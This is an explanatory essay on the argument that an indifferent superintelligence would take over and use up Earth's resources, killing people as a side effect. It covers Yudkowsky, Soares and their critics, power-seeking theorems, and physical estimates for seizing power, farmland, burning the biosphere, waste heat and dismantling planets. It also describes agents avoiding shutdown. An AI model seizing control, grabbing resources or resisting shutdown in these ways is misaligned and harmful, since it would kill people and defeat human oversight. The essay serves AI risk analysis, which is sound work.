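# Would an AI that does not value humans use up the Earth, and is a little concern for humans easier to instil than full concern?

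## The two claims and the questions that decide them

Some researchers believe that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than all of humanity at nearly every task, including science and engineering, would end human life if it had its own goals and they gave no weight to people. They expect it would put the Earth's energy and matter to other uses, and people would die as a side effect. The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Their critics include people who also expect AI to be very dangerous, such as Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend).

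The view joins two claims, and either could be true without the other.

### What the claims are

Claim one is that if an AI is extremely capable and truly indifferent to people, it will use up things they need to live. After readers misread his post, Soares (2023) added a line at the top of *But why would the AI kill us?* to clarify that he was discussing an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" and to sentient life in general. Whether any real AI would be like that is a separate question, so a person can accept claim one and still think extinction unlikely.

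Claim one also depends on the AI being "extremely capable". Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. An AI that is less likely to win has less motive to fight, because cooperation may serve it better. So claim one is safest as a claim about an AI that has already taken over or is sure that it can. Takeover here means that AIs acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power on Earth.

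Claim two compares how hard it is to give an AI full concern for humans with how hard it is to give it a small concern. An AI with full concern has caring about humans and what they value as a main goal. An AI with a small concern has a preference just strong enough that it spends a tiny share of its resources on people, perhaps a billionth. Soares thinks instilling the small concern is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", though one would expect it to be much easier. He requires the concern to hold "in the limit of capability, under reflection", which means that it must still protect people when the AI can do nearly anything that physics allows, and that it must survive the AI's own examination and revision of its goals. An AI that treats people kindly today may not meet either condition.

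Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest statement in the online supplement to their 2025 book, on a page titled *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They write that the AI has to care about people "in precisely the right way, at least a tiny amount". They argue that the difficulty lies in getting it to care in the right way, and hardly at all in getting it to care enough.

Claim two is a comparison, so it does not by itself predict anything bad. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 attempts to build a superintelligence would produce full concern for humans. If claim two is right, perhaps 12 would produce at least a little concern, so only 2 of the 90 AIs without full concern would care about people at all. If claim two is wrong and 60 attempts would produce at least a little concern, 50 of those 90 AIs would care. But if 95 of every 100 attempts produced full concern,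 claim two could be true and there would still be little to fear. Claim two is alarming only if full concern is also hard to instil, which Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

Claim two is also ambiguous about what counts as success. In the comments under his post, Soares granted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he does not count as sparing anyone. The supplement sometimes sets an even higher standard, a "wonderful future", and argues that very few kinds of small concern would lead to one. Christiano, in the comments under Soares's post, asked whether people would survive. A cramped and badly governed reservation would meet Christiano's standard but not the supplement's, so it matters which of these outcomes an argument for claim two rules out.

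### Goals and intelligence

Both claims treat the AI as an optimiser, a system that searches for the actions that best achieve its goals and takes them. Stockfish, a chess program, is a narrow example. It has no feelings about chess, but it defends its pieces and exploits mistakes as though it wanted to win. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that they use "want" to describe this kind of behaviour, without implying feelings.

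An optimiser pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals only because they help it achieve something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that certain instrumental goals would help with almost any final goal, among them staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. An AI that computes digits of pi and an AI that makes paperclips have unrelated final goals, but both can do more of what they pursue with more energy. This is why claim one can apply to an AI whose final goals nobody knows.

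Bostrom's other thesis in that paper, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to find effective means to an end, through skills such as prediction and planning. If this is right, we can't assume that a mind clever enough to take over the world would also be wise enough to treat people well. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths. Bostrom argued that even if a fully rational being would recognise those truths and act on them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to do so.

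Müller and Cannon objected in 2021 that the argument from superintelligence to human extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argued that predictions of superintelligence are about general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower, instrumental kind. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that the argument needs only the instrumental kind throughout. This seems right for claim one, since all the harm in it comes from the AI's skill at finding means to its goals.

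*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that intelligence as we know it evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so intelligence comes with values built in. On this view, a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic. The objection gives some reason to doubt that an AI would pursue a very trivial goal, but less reason to think it would spare humans, because values that serve an organism's own survival need not include the survival of others.

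The more important limit on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in a footnote, is that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible and implies nothing about which are easy to build. Defenders of the extinction argument sometimes overlook this. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, found 12 speakers who argued from misaligned goals to extinction, and one step in the usual argument was that most possible goals have no place for humans. That may well be true, but developers do not pick goals at random from the possible ones. They train models on human writing and then on human judgements of the models' behaviour, so it takes a separate argument to show that the resulting goals will be as foreign to people as randomly chosen ones. Bostrom did think an AI devoted to calculating pi would probably be technically easier to build than one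 with humane values, but he wrote that in 2012, before developers trained AIs in this way.

### Indifferent and hostile

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that AI is dangerous because human survival requires scarce resources, for which an AI may have other uses. They described resentment, the usual motive of machines that kill people in films, as science fiction.

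The difference can be put in a line of algebra. Let *g* be what the AI gains for its other goals by taking some resource, after subtracting the cost of taking it. Let *h* be the harm to people, and let *w* be the weight the AI gives to that harm. The AI takes the resource whenever

*g* > *w* × *h*.

An indifferent AI has *w* = 0, so it takes whatever yields a net gain and leaves the rest. A hostile AI has a negative *w* and would harm people even at some loss to itself. An AI with a positive *w* spares people whenever the gain from harming them is small enough.

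An indifferent AI might still attack people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. This would look like hatred to the victims, but the attack would serve some other goal, and the AI would have no reason to attack if it had an easier way to achieve that goal. Indifference is also only a single point on a scale. Christiano estimated that an AI would gain very little by killing everyone, between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. If he is right, *g* is so small that even a minute *w*, positive or negative, would determine whether the AI did so. That is why he called the question of tiny preferences the crux, and why claim one cannot settle the discussion.

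### How the claims lead to extinction

Set out as steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence, and it takes over.
2. It does not have full concern for people.
3. It does not have even a small concern for them. (Claim two is the reason for moving from step 2 to this one.)
4. An AI with no concern for people has uses for what they need to live, and takes it. (This is claim one.)
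5. Nothing else protects people.
6. So people die.

If step 3, 4 or 5 fails, the conclusion no longer follows. Soares agrees that this is true of his own post. When pressed in the comments, he wrote that claim one "alone is not enough" to show that people will probably die from AI, and that the argument also needs the claim that AI is unlikely to care about us at all.

Step 5 is easy to overlook. An AI that cares nothing for people might keep them because they are useful, or because some other power would pay for their survival or punish their destruction. For example, *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that is stronger than humans. In the model, people can make robbery unprofitable by threatening to produce only what they need to subsist, so a patient AI does better by paying in advance for their goods.

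Steps 1 and 2 have a large literature. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's case into four parts: that superintelligence is reachable, that it would be unaligned, that it would overpower human oversight and that the first failure would be final. Claim one is a small item under the second part, labelled "indifference suffices for lethality". Kraus regards it as unsettled how hard alignment is, whether a takeover would succeed and what happens before superintelligence arrives. The two claims concern what happens once an AI that lacks full concern holds power.

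The steps also do not cover every way that people could die. Christiano thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with a chance nearer to 50% than to 99%, but mostly from other causes. AIs might fight one another and seize whatever helps them win. Weaker AIs might kill many people while taking over. Or an AI might have particular preferences that conflict with human survival, such as for turning the Earth into one giant datacentre. He thought each of these was more likely than death as a by-product of pure indifference. So if claim one is false, a takeover would be less deadly in one respect, but that would not make it safe.

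### Where the argument came from

The most quoted phrase comes from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), which existed in draft by August 2006. In a passage about an AI with molecular nanotechnology, Yudkowsky writes that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* in November 2007 and published it in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. Bostrom's two theses of 2012 put these ideas into the form that philosophers now discuss.

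Soares's post of 17 April 2023 covers claim one at length and claim two in a few lines. The comments beneath it, chiefly those by Christiano and Carl Shulman, contain much of the best criticism of both. In September 2024 Yudkowsky published *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay answering the suggestion that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The online supplement has a page for the chapter on what such an AI would want, and its two central points roughly match the two claims. They are that nearly every problem has a more efficient solution than keeping humans around, and that an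 AI will probably not care about people even slightly.

### Answering the wrong claim

The most common mistake in this debate is to answer an objection to one claim by defending the other. Yudkowsky complained that his opponents did something similar. When he argued that the size of the Solar System gives an indifferent AI no reason to spare the Earth, people replied that the AI would love us as parents do. He expected that if he had argued against parental love instead, they would have replied that the Solar System is large.

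Defenders can do the same thing. Yudkowsky's essay compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman who will not send you $77 merely because he can afford it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks an AI would spare us just because doing so would take so little of its resources. But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, it doesn't answer someone who thinks the AI would care a little about saving us, since Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted.

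The exchange under Soares's post shows how hard it is to discuss the two claims separately. Christiano objected that an AI would give up so little by sparing people that even the tiniest preference for doing so would decide the matter. Soares called this off topic, because his post assumed an AI with no such preference. Shulman answered that the post itself had addressed objections about how little an AI would give up by leaving people alone, which raises the question of what weak reasons might be enough for it to do so. I think Soares was right about the logic of claim one, but Shulman was right that readers who ask why an AI would kill us usually want to know about more than that claim.

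### The questions in order

Seven questions decide how much of the argument stands.

1. What would the AI take from the Earth, and how would that kill people? Claim one needs a physical account of this.
2. Would the AI ever have enough? If its goals could be fully satisfied with a modest amount of energy, it might stop before people were in danger.
3. Would it have selfish reasons to keep people alive, such as trade, information or caution about other powers?
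4. What would sparing people cost it? If the AI is wholly indifferent, any net cost is too much. If it is not, the size of the cost sets how strong its concern must be.
5. What does a small concern buy? The weight of a goal in an AI's preferences and the share of resources that goal receives can differ greatly, and a small weight may earn no share at all.
6. How hard is a small concern to instil, compared with full concern? This is claim two itself, and much turns on whether an AI that picks up some human values and misses others would still leave people alive.
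7. What does the evidence show? Humans sometimes protect creatures they have no use for, and present AI models often behave as if they cared about people, but it is disputed how far either fact carries over to a superintelligence.

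## List what the AI would take from Earth and how that would kill people

### The net-gain rule

An indifferent AI would not have to choose between the Earth and the rest of the Solar System, since, as Soares wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?*, "it can just harvest both". This answers a common objection to claim one, that an AI wanting more matter and energy could go to space, which contains far more of both, and leave people alone. The AI would take whatever yields a net gain, and the size of the Sun does not change the net gain from taking a wheat field.

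While machines are scarce, this rule also has to count what a machine in the wheat field could have gathered somewhere better. Suppose a machine takes 1 unit of energy a year to build and run, and gathers 100 units a year on an asteroid but only 3 in the field. An AI with ten machines would send all ten to the asteroid. But machines can build more machines, and once the best sites in space are full, a machine in the field still gathers three times the energy it uses. So the abundance of space can change the order in which the AI takes things, which may give people some time, but it doesn't protect the field from an AI that keeps expanding.

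The AI would probably use the Earth's resources first, because its early computers, mines and factories would all be here. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that launching a kilogram into orbit costs roughly $1,500. A solar panel in a suitable orbit gathers three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground, but orbital data centres would match the total cost of those on Earth only if launch costs fell to around $100 per kilogram. Forethought thinks this could happen within three to five years if SpaceX keeps the development of its Starship rocket on track. An AI might then move much of its industry into space quite early, though under the net-gain rule it would still use the Earth.

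An AI whose goals concerned only software would still need physical resources. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page in Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, compares such an AI to humans, who evolved above ground and have no special feelings about what lies a hundred metres down, but dig giant mines because they want things made of metal.

### Power and industry

After a takeover, the AI would begin by taking what people have already built. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. Data centres use only a small part of this, but Scientific American reports that they will account for nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand between now and 2030. It also reports that local officials have begun to resist new data centres because of the land, power and cooling water they take, but an AI in control could ignore this resistance.

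An AI that took over the power supply could kill billions of people without attacking anyone. Factory-made nitrogen fertiliser grows the food of roughly half the world's population, and getting food to people depends on fuel, refrigeration and lorries. If the AI diverted these resources to its own construction projects, famine would follow within months.

The AI might not use up the Earth immediately, because it would have too few robots to replace human workers. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how quickly AIs could expand physical production, therefore starts with a stage in which AIs direct human labourers, which it argues could raise output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the labourers, and robot factories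 could copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology. The essay introduces nanotechnology only in the last stage, when machines would build things on a very small scale, within the limits of physics.

Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* reaches a similar rate using economists' tables of what each industry buys from the others. It estimates that if labour were free, the economy could double roughly every year, with no hard barrier from shortages of raw materials. Ten such doublings would multiply the economy by about a thousand.

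### Land

Much of the energy for this growth could come from solar panels on the ground. The world's cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres, and the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface averages roughly 170 watts per square metre over day and night. Panels that converted a fifth of that sunlight would produce about 540 trillion watts on the cropland alone, which is 27 times what humanity uses now. An industry that started at humanity's current energy use and doubled it every year would need that much in under five years.

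The AI would probably build in sunny deserts first. But farmland is also easy to build on because it is flat, already cleared and close to roads and power lines, and an indifferent AI would not care about the lost harvest.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this could happen even without a sudden takeover. In one scenario, robots gain legal rights and become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Covering farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing food, and people can no longer afford to compete for the land. In some regions, pollution also builds up that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines. Most of the remaining people die within a few years of the end of agriculture, although nobody set out to kill them. The paper presents this as a future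 to prevent, not an inevitable one.

### Living matter as fuel

Soares also suggested that the AI would burn the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth. He recalled, without rechecking the calculation, that burning a square metre of it gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area.

- **Mass.** Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. About 470 billion are on land and only 6 billion in the sea, with most of the rest deep underground. Spread over the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land, 470 billion tonnes come to 3.2 kilograms per square metre.
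- **Energy.** Resilience's *The Earth’s Battery Is Running Low* reports an estimate that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon in living matter hold about 35 zettajoules (35 × 10²¹ joules) of chemical energy. This is 35 million joules per kilogram of carbon, so the average square metre of land holds about 110 million joules.
- **Sunlight.** At 170 watts, a square metre receives about 15 million joules in 24 hours.

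The ratio for land is a little over seven, so Soares remembered the figure roughly correctly. For the whole globe, including oceans, it is about two and a half.

However, the AI can burn a forest only once, while sunlight arrives every day. In about five weeks, a solar panel that converted a fifth of the light would gather as much energy as the plants beneath it contained. All the living matter on Earth holds about 19 zettajoules, which is about 30 years of humanity's present energy use but only 1.3 days of the sunlight Earth intercepts. Burning forests might be worthwhile in the first few years, when the AI's industry was not much bigger than ours. Later the AI would gain much more from the land than from the plants on it. In a comment under Soares's post, Christiano granted that an AI could develop slightly faster by harvesting the biosphere, but he called this a "rounding error" compared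 with what it gains by expanding without regard for the human habitat.

If the AI did burn everything that lives on land, people would starve rather than suffocate. The fires would use only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the air. They would also raise carbon dioxide by up to 220 parts per million, about half its current level, but the crops would have burned before the changed climate could damage them.

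The same figures show that Yudkowsky's remark about people being made of atoms can mislead. Bar-On and colleagues put the carbon in all human bodies at 0.06 billion tonnes. Burning it would release as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in twelve seconds. An indifferent AI might still take the carbon if it were easy to collect, but the loss of food and a livable climate would kill people well before their value as fuel mattered.

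### Waste heat and the oceans

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate. A surface at absolute temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The Earth absorbs an average of 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so it settles at the temperature at which it radiates 240 watts, which is 255 kelvin or −18 °C. (The ground is about 33 degrees warmer than this because the atmosphere traps heat.) If industry adds *q* watts per square metre, the balance becomes

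σ*T*⁴ = 240 + *q*.

To raise *T* by 5 degrees, *q* must be about 19 watts per square metre. Over the whole Earth this comes to 10,000 trillion watts, or 500 times humanity's present energy use. The ground would also warm by about 5 degrees, and then further, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. This and other feedbacks might make the warming two or three times as large. Raising *T* by 30 degrees would take 134 watts per square metre, or about 3,400 times present energy use. Even without feedbacks, that would bring the average surface temperature to about 45 °C. Many machines can work at such temperatures, but few people could survive them for long without cooling.

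Solar panels on the ground would add little to this heat, since the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. An industry this large would instead need nuclear power, or energy beamed down from space. Seawater contains enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear fusion, to boil the oceans several thousand times, so fuel would not be the limit.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the oceans to boil. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their supplement, says that the AI could use seawater as coolant for its computers. The oceans have a mass of about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms. Heating a kilogram of cold seawater to 100 °C takes about 0.38 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.26 million. Boiling away the oceans would therefore take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, which is all the sunlight the Earth intercepts in about 670 years,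 or the Sun's entire output for ten seconds.

The oceans would not boil early on. To boil them within a year, the AI would have to produce heat six million times as fast as humanity now uses energy, and people would have died of heat long before then. Boiling the oceans would also solve the AI's cooling problem only temporarily, since the steam would still have to lose its heat to space.

### The rock

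The Earth makes up about half the mass of the four inner planets, so an AI that needed rock and metal near the Sun would have a use for it. At first it would mine the crust to build factories and computers on the Earth. Getting material for building in space would take less energy from smaller bodies, because launching a kilogram from the Earth takes at least 63 million joules, compared with 9 million from Mercury.

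To take the whole planet apart, the AI would need about 2.5 × 10³² joules to overcome the Earth's gravity. The sunlight that reaches the Earth would take 45 million years to supply that much energy, but the Sun's total output would supply it in about eight days. Dismantling the Earth would kill everyone still on it, but an AI could do it in a reasonable time only after harnessing much of the Sun's power.

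### The Sun

*On Eating the Sun* argues that an advanced AI would want the Sun for computing. Physics limits a computer's calculations per second in proportion to its energy, nearly all of which is locked in its mass, and the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years. The essay therefore predicts that an advanced AI would turn at least half of the Sun into computers, fuel and other equipment. It gives 10,000 years as a deliberately cautious estimate of how long this would take. Even before then, the AI could collect the Sun's light.

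It would probably do so with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light. Smith (2022), in *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, judged this a better design than the solid shell of science fiction. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to build one by taking Mercury apart and turning it into mirrors. They wanted to know whether a civilisation could gather enough energy to colonise other galaxies.

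Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. If half of that became mirrors spread over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, each square metre would have 3.9 kilograms, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg thought a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame would be enough. The mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Pulling all of Mercury apart against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes.

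That energy is needed before the full swarm exists, so the swarm has to power its own construction. In their calculation, the project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch, and electric launchers use a tenth of the delivered energy to throw material off the planet. Turning the material into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years. The new collectors then send power back to Mercury to launch more material. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

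By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a square metre of collector gathers enough energy in about three days to launch the material for another, so the speed of the project depends mainly on the five years of processing. If an AI cut this to six months, the same calculation would give a total of about five or six years. Armstrong and Sandberg were imagining humans with automated factories. They assumed only that self-copying machines and AI would be available within the next few millennia, so their timetable does not show how soon the work could start.

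A complete swarm would block the Earth's sunlight and stop plants from growing unless the AI made some effort to leave a moving gap for it. Soares wrote that the biosphere would freeze over, but according to the supplement, infrared radiation from the solar panels would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. Either could happen, depending on where the waste heat goes. Most of the energy the collectors absorb would eventually leave them as infrared radiation. If the swarm radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does today, all of it as infrared radiation. If the AI directed the waste heat away from the planets, the Earth would freeze.

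### What would kill people first

Christiano thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was much more important than the Dyson swarm and easier to believe. The calculations support him in that the climate damage would come first, at least if most of the early growth happens on Earth. This table shows how many times today's energy use of 20 trillion watts must double to reach each stage.

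| Energy use compared with today's | Doublings | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 27 times | 5 | Solar panels could fill all the cropland |
| 500 times | 9 | Waste heat warms the Earth by 5 °C, before feedbacks |
| 3,400 times | 12 | Waste heat warms the Earth by 30 °C, before feedbacks |
| 6 million times | 23 | A year's waste heat could boil the oceans |
| 19 trillion times | 44 | The AI uses the Sun's whole output |

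At one doubling a year, people would lose their farmland within about five years and face deadly heat within about twelve. If the AI began building a swarm at the same time, on Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, the swarm would take more than 25 years to darken the Earth noticeably. The order could change if the AI moved its industry into space early. It would have good reason to, since heat is easier to shed from radiators spread across space than from a planet's surface. The Earth might then stay fairly cool until the swarm blocked the sunlight.

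The loss of fertiliser, fuel and farmland would kill most people, but a few might survive for years on stored food or in greenhouses with their own power supply. Nobody could survive the later stages, because no shelter people could build would outlast the dismantling of the planet. So the AI would have to keep expanding long after it had more energy than humanity has ever used to kill *everyone*, though much less expansion would be enough to kill billions.

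Some of the people who disagree most with Yudkowsky and Soares about the final outcome accept this part of their argument. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. But it agrees that the very fast growth of factories, power plants and computers after a takeover would kill people by default if the AIs had no motive to keep them alive. It lists boiling the oceans, using the biosphere for energy and material, and taking the Earth apart among the ways this might happen. Redwood Research expects many people to survive mainly because the AIs may well have a motive to keep them alive, which is an objection to other steps of the argument.

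### If advanced nanotechnology is impossible

One commenter under Soares's post objected that arguments about taking people apart for their atoms depend on extremely efficient nanotechnology, which may never exist. The commenter said that more intelligence cannot get round the laws of thermodynamics, and suspected that swarms of tiny machines that multiply exponentially are impossible for similar reasons. Another reader replied that living cells already copy themselves, and that an AI could engineer plants or microbes to do some of the work instead.

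The objection is serious for some versions of the story. Without nanotechnology, an AI probably could not turn forests, cities and people into computers within days. Dismantling the Earth would also be much harder, because ordinary machinery would have to handle an enormous mass of hot rock.

But most items on the list do not need nanotechnology. Diverting power and fertiliser takes no new physical technology. Covering farmland takes solar panels, which factories already make in huge numbers, and burning forests takes even less technology. Heating the whole Earth needs a very large power supply, probably from fusion, but ordinary machines could use that power. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm uses mirrors, heat engines and electric launchers, and they thought a major government could already set up a small mining operation of this kind on Mercury, though at great expense.

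These steps do require machines that can build more machines without human help. Human industry already reproduces itself with human workers, and a tree grows from an acorn that weighs a gram, so physics allows growth of this kind. It is unclear how completely AIs could automate industry and how fast it would then grow. If that growth took decades, people would live longer under the AI's control, and the AI would depend on their labour for longer. The objection is therefore stronger against predictions of a sudden takeover than against claim one, which concerns what an indifferent AI does once it no longer needs human help.

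## Check whether its goals would ever be satisfied with less

Most goals would not require an AI to boil the oceans. An AI that wanted only to run three billion watts of computers could do so with about 90 square kilometres of solar panels, and people could live beside it without much trouble. Claim one therefore also requires that the AI's goals "can be better achieved with more resources", a condition Soares includes in *But why would the AI kill us?* A goal is open-ended if this stays true however much the AI already has. One example is making as many paperclips as possible. An AI might pursue even a goal that looks limited, such as making eighty paperclips, without limit.

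The claim does not need every AI to have an open-ended goal. One would be enough, if it were powerful and nothing stopped it.

### The formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. Their model works like this:

1. The world consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state.
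2. The agent has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce more.
3. The agent gives the final state of each region a score and adds the scores together, so that *U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ.
4. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score for that region is the same whatever happens there.
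5. The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest *U*.

The argument depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some extra. A solar farm is roughly like this, since it eventually produces more energy than it took to build.

Suppose people live in region H, the agent is indifferent to H, and H offers a cheap lunch that the agent can start with resources its best plan leaves idle. The first theorem is that at least one of the best plans then takes resources from H. The proof is that taking them cannot lower the agent's score in H, because that score never changes, and cannot lower its score anywhere else, because the agent gets back everything it borrowed.

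This shows only that the agent loses nothing by taking the resources. The second theorem adds the condition that the agent can achieve a better result elsewhere with the resources from H than without them. In that case, *every* best plan takes something from H.

The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares a little about H. Let Δ be the most that anything happening in H could change the agent's score. If the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ, every best plan still takes something from H.

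Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that the theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's informal argument obvious. The theorems are still useful because they show which assumption a modest AI would violate.

### An example with two regions

Suppose the agent makes paperclips in a desert that holds 100 units of energy, and each unit is enough for one paperclip. Region H holds another 10 units. To collect them, the agent must lend H one unit, which it can spare and later gets back. The table shows how the agent's choice depends on its goals.

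| What the agent values | Score if it leaves H alone | Score if it takes the energy | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every paperclip, and nothing in H | 100 | 110 | Takes it |
| Every paperclip, and an untouched H as much as 5 paperclips | 105 | 110 | Takes it |
| Every paperclip, and an untouched H as much as 12 paperclips | 112 | 110 | Leaves H alone |
| The first 80 paperclips, and nothing in H | 80 | 80 | Either |

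The agent in the last row can already do everything it wants with the energy in the desert, so it has no reason either to take the energy in H or to leave it there. Even a slight disadvantage to entering H would keep it out. So the second theorem does not apply to a goal that the agent can fully achieve with what it has.

The theorems also don't establish how much the agent takes. A plan that removed one barrel of oil from H would satisfy them. To get a stronger result, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described a toy world in which every region contains a row of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to H, and the other regions have at least as many 0s as H has bits, it destroys all the bits in H or all but one. The condition about 0s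 ensures that the agent does not run out of 0s to change.

An agent that cares about H doesn't leave H alone in this toy world either. It changes some of the 0s to 1s and destroys nearly all the rest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares took this as a warning that an AI with its own preferences about the place where people live would rearrange it to suit those preferences.

The model makes several other simplifications. The agent knows the results of its actions and always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, so smoke from one never drifts into another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares granted that the model cannot be used to predict when a limited system would begin to behave this way. But they expected that a powerful system that only roughly maximised its score would also strip a region if it could work out how.

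Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, found the results for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. He wrote that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. So he accepts something close to claim one. He objected that the model does not show why an AI would be indifferent, since designers could give the human region a large weight. This objection would be good if designers wrote an AI's goals by hand, but developers now train AIs instead, and it is disputed how reliably training can produce that weight.

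Thorstad also suggested giving the AI a bounded utility function, one that never rises above a fixed ceiling. This helps less than it seems to, because a score can keep rising towards a ceiling without reaching it. Suppose *x* paperclips are worth *x*/(*x* + 100). The score never reaches 1, but 110 paperclips are still worth more than 100, so an indifferent agent takes the energy in H. Once it has a million paperclips, ten more add about a billionth to its score. An indifferent agent would still take them, but even a small concern for people could outweigh a gain that small.

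### Theorems about power

The model above starts from an agent whose goal we know. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, asked what agents would tend to do across many different goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ near 1 is very patient. They defined the power of a state *s* as

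Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent gets from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) makes power measure only what the agent can still achieve. The fraction in front stops power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state has a lot of power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

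Suppose one state leads to all the futures that a second state does, apart from the names of the states, and perhaps to more. Turner and colleagues shuffled an arbitrary set of rewards among the states in every possible way. They proved that the first state has more power than the second in at least as many of these shuffles as the reverse. They also proved that, under similar conditions, optimal agents tend to move towards the state with more options.

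For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a building and settle in any of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to shutdown and the three rooms. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the agent enters the building in the other 18. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would also tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but did not prove it.

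The theorems describe optimal behaviour for shuffled rewards, but developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrated this with a man who can either help an old lady across the street or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values would favour one of the crimes. That doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and his ability to learn right from wrong.

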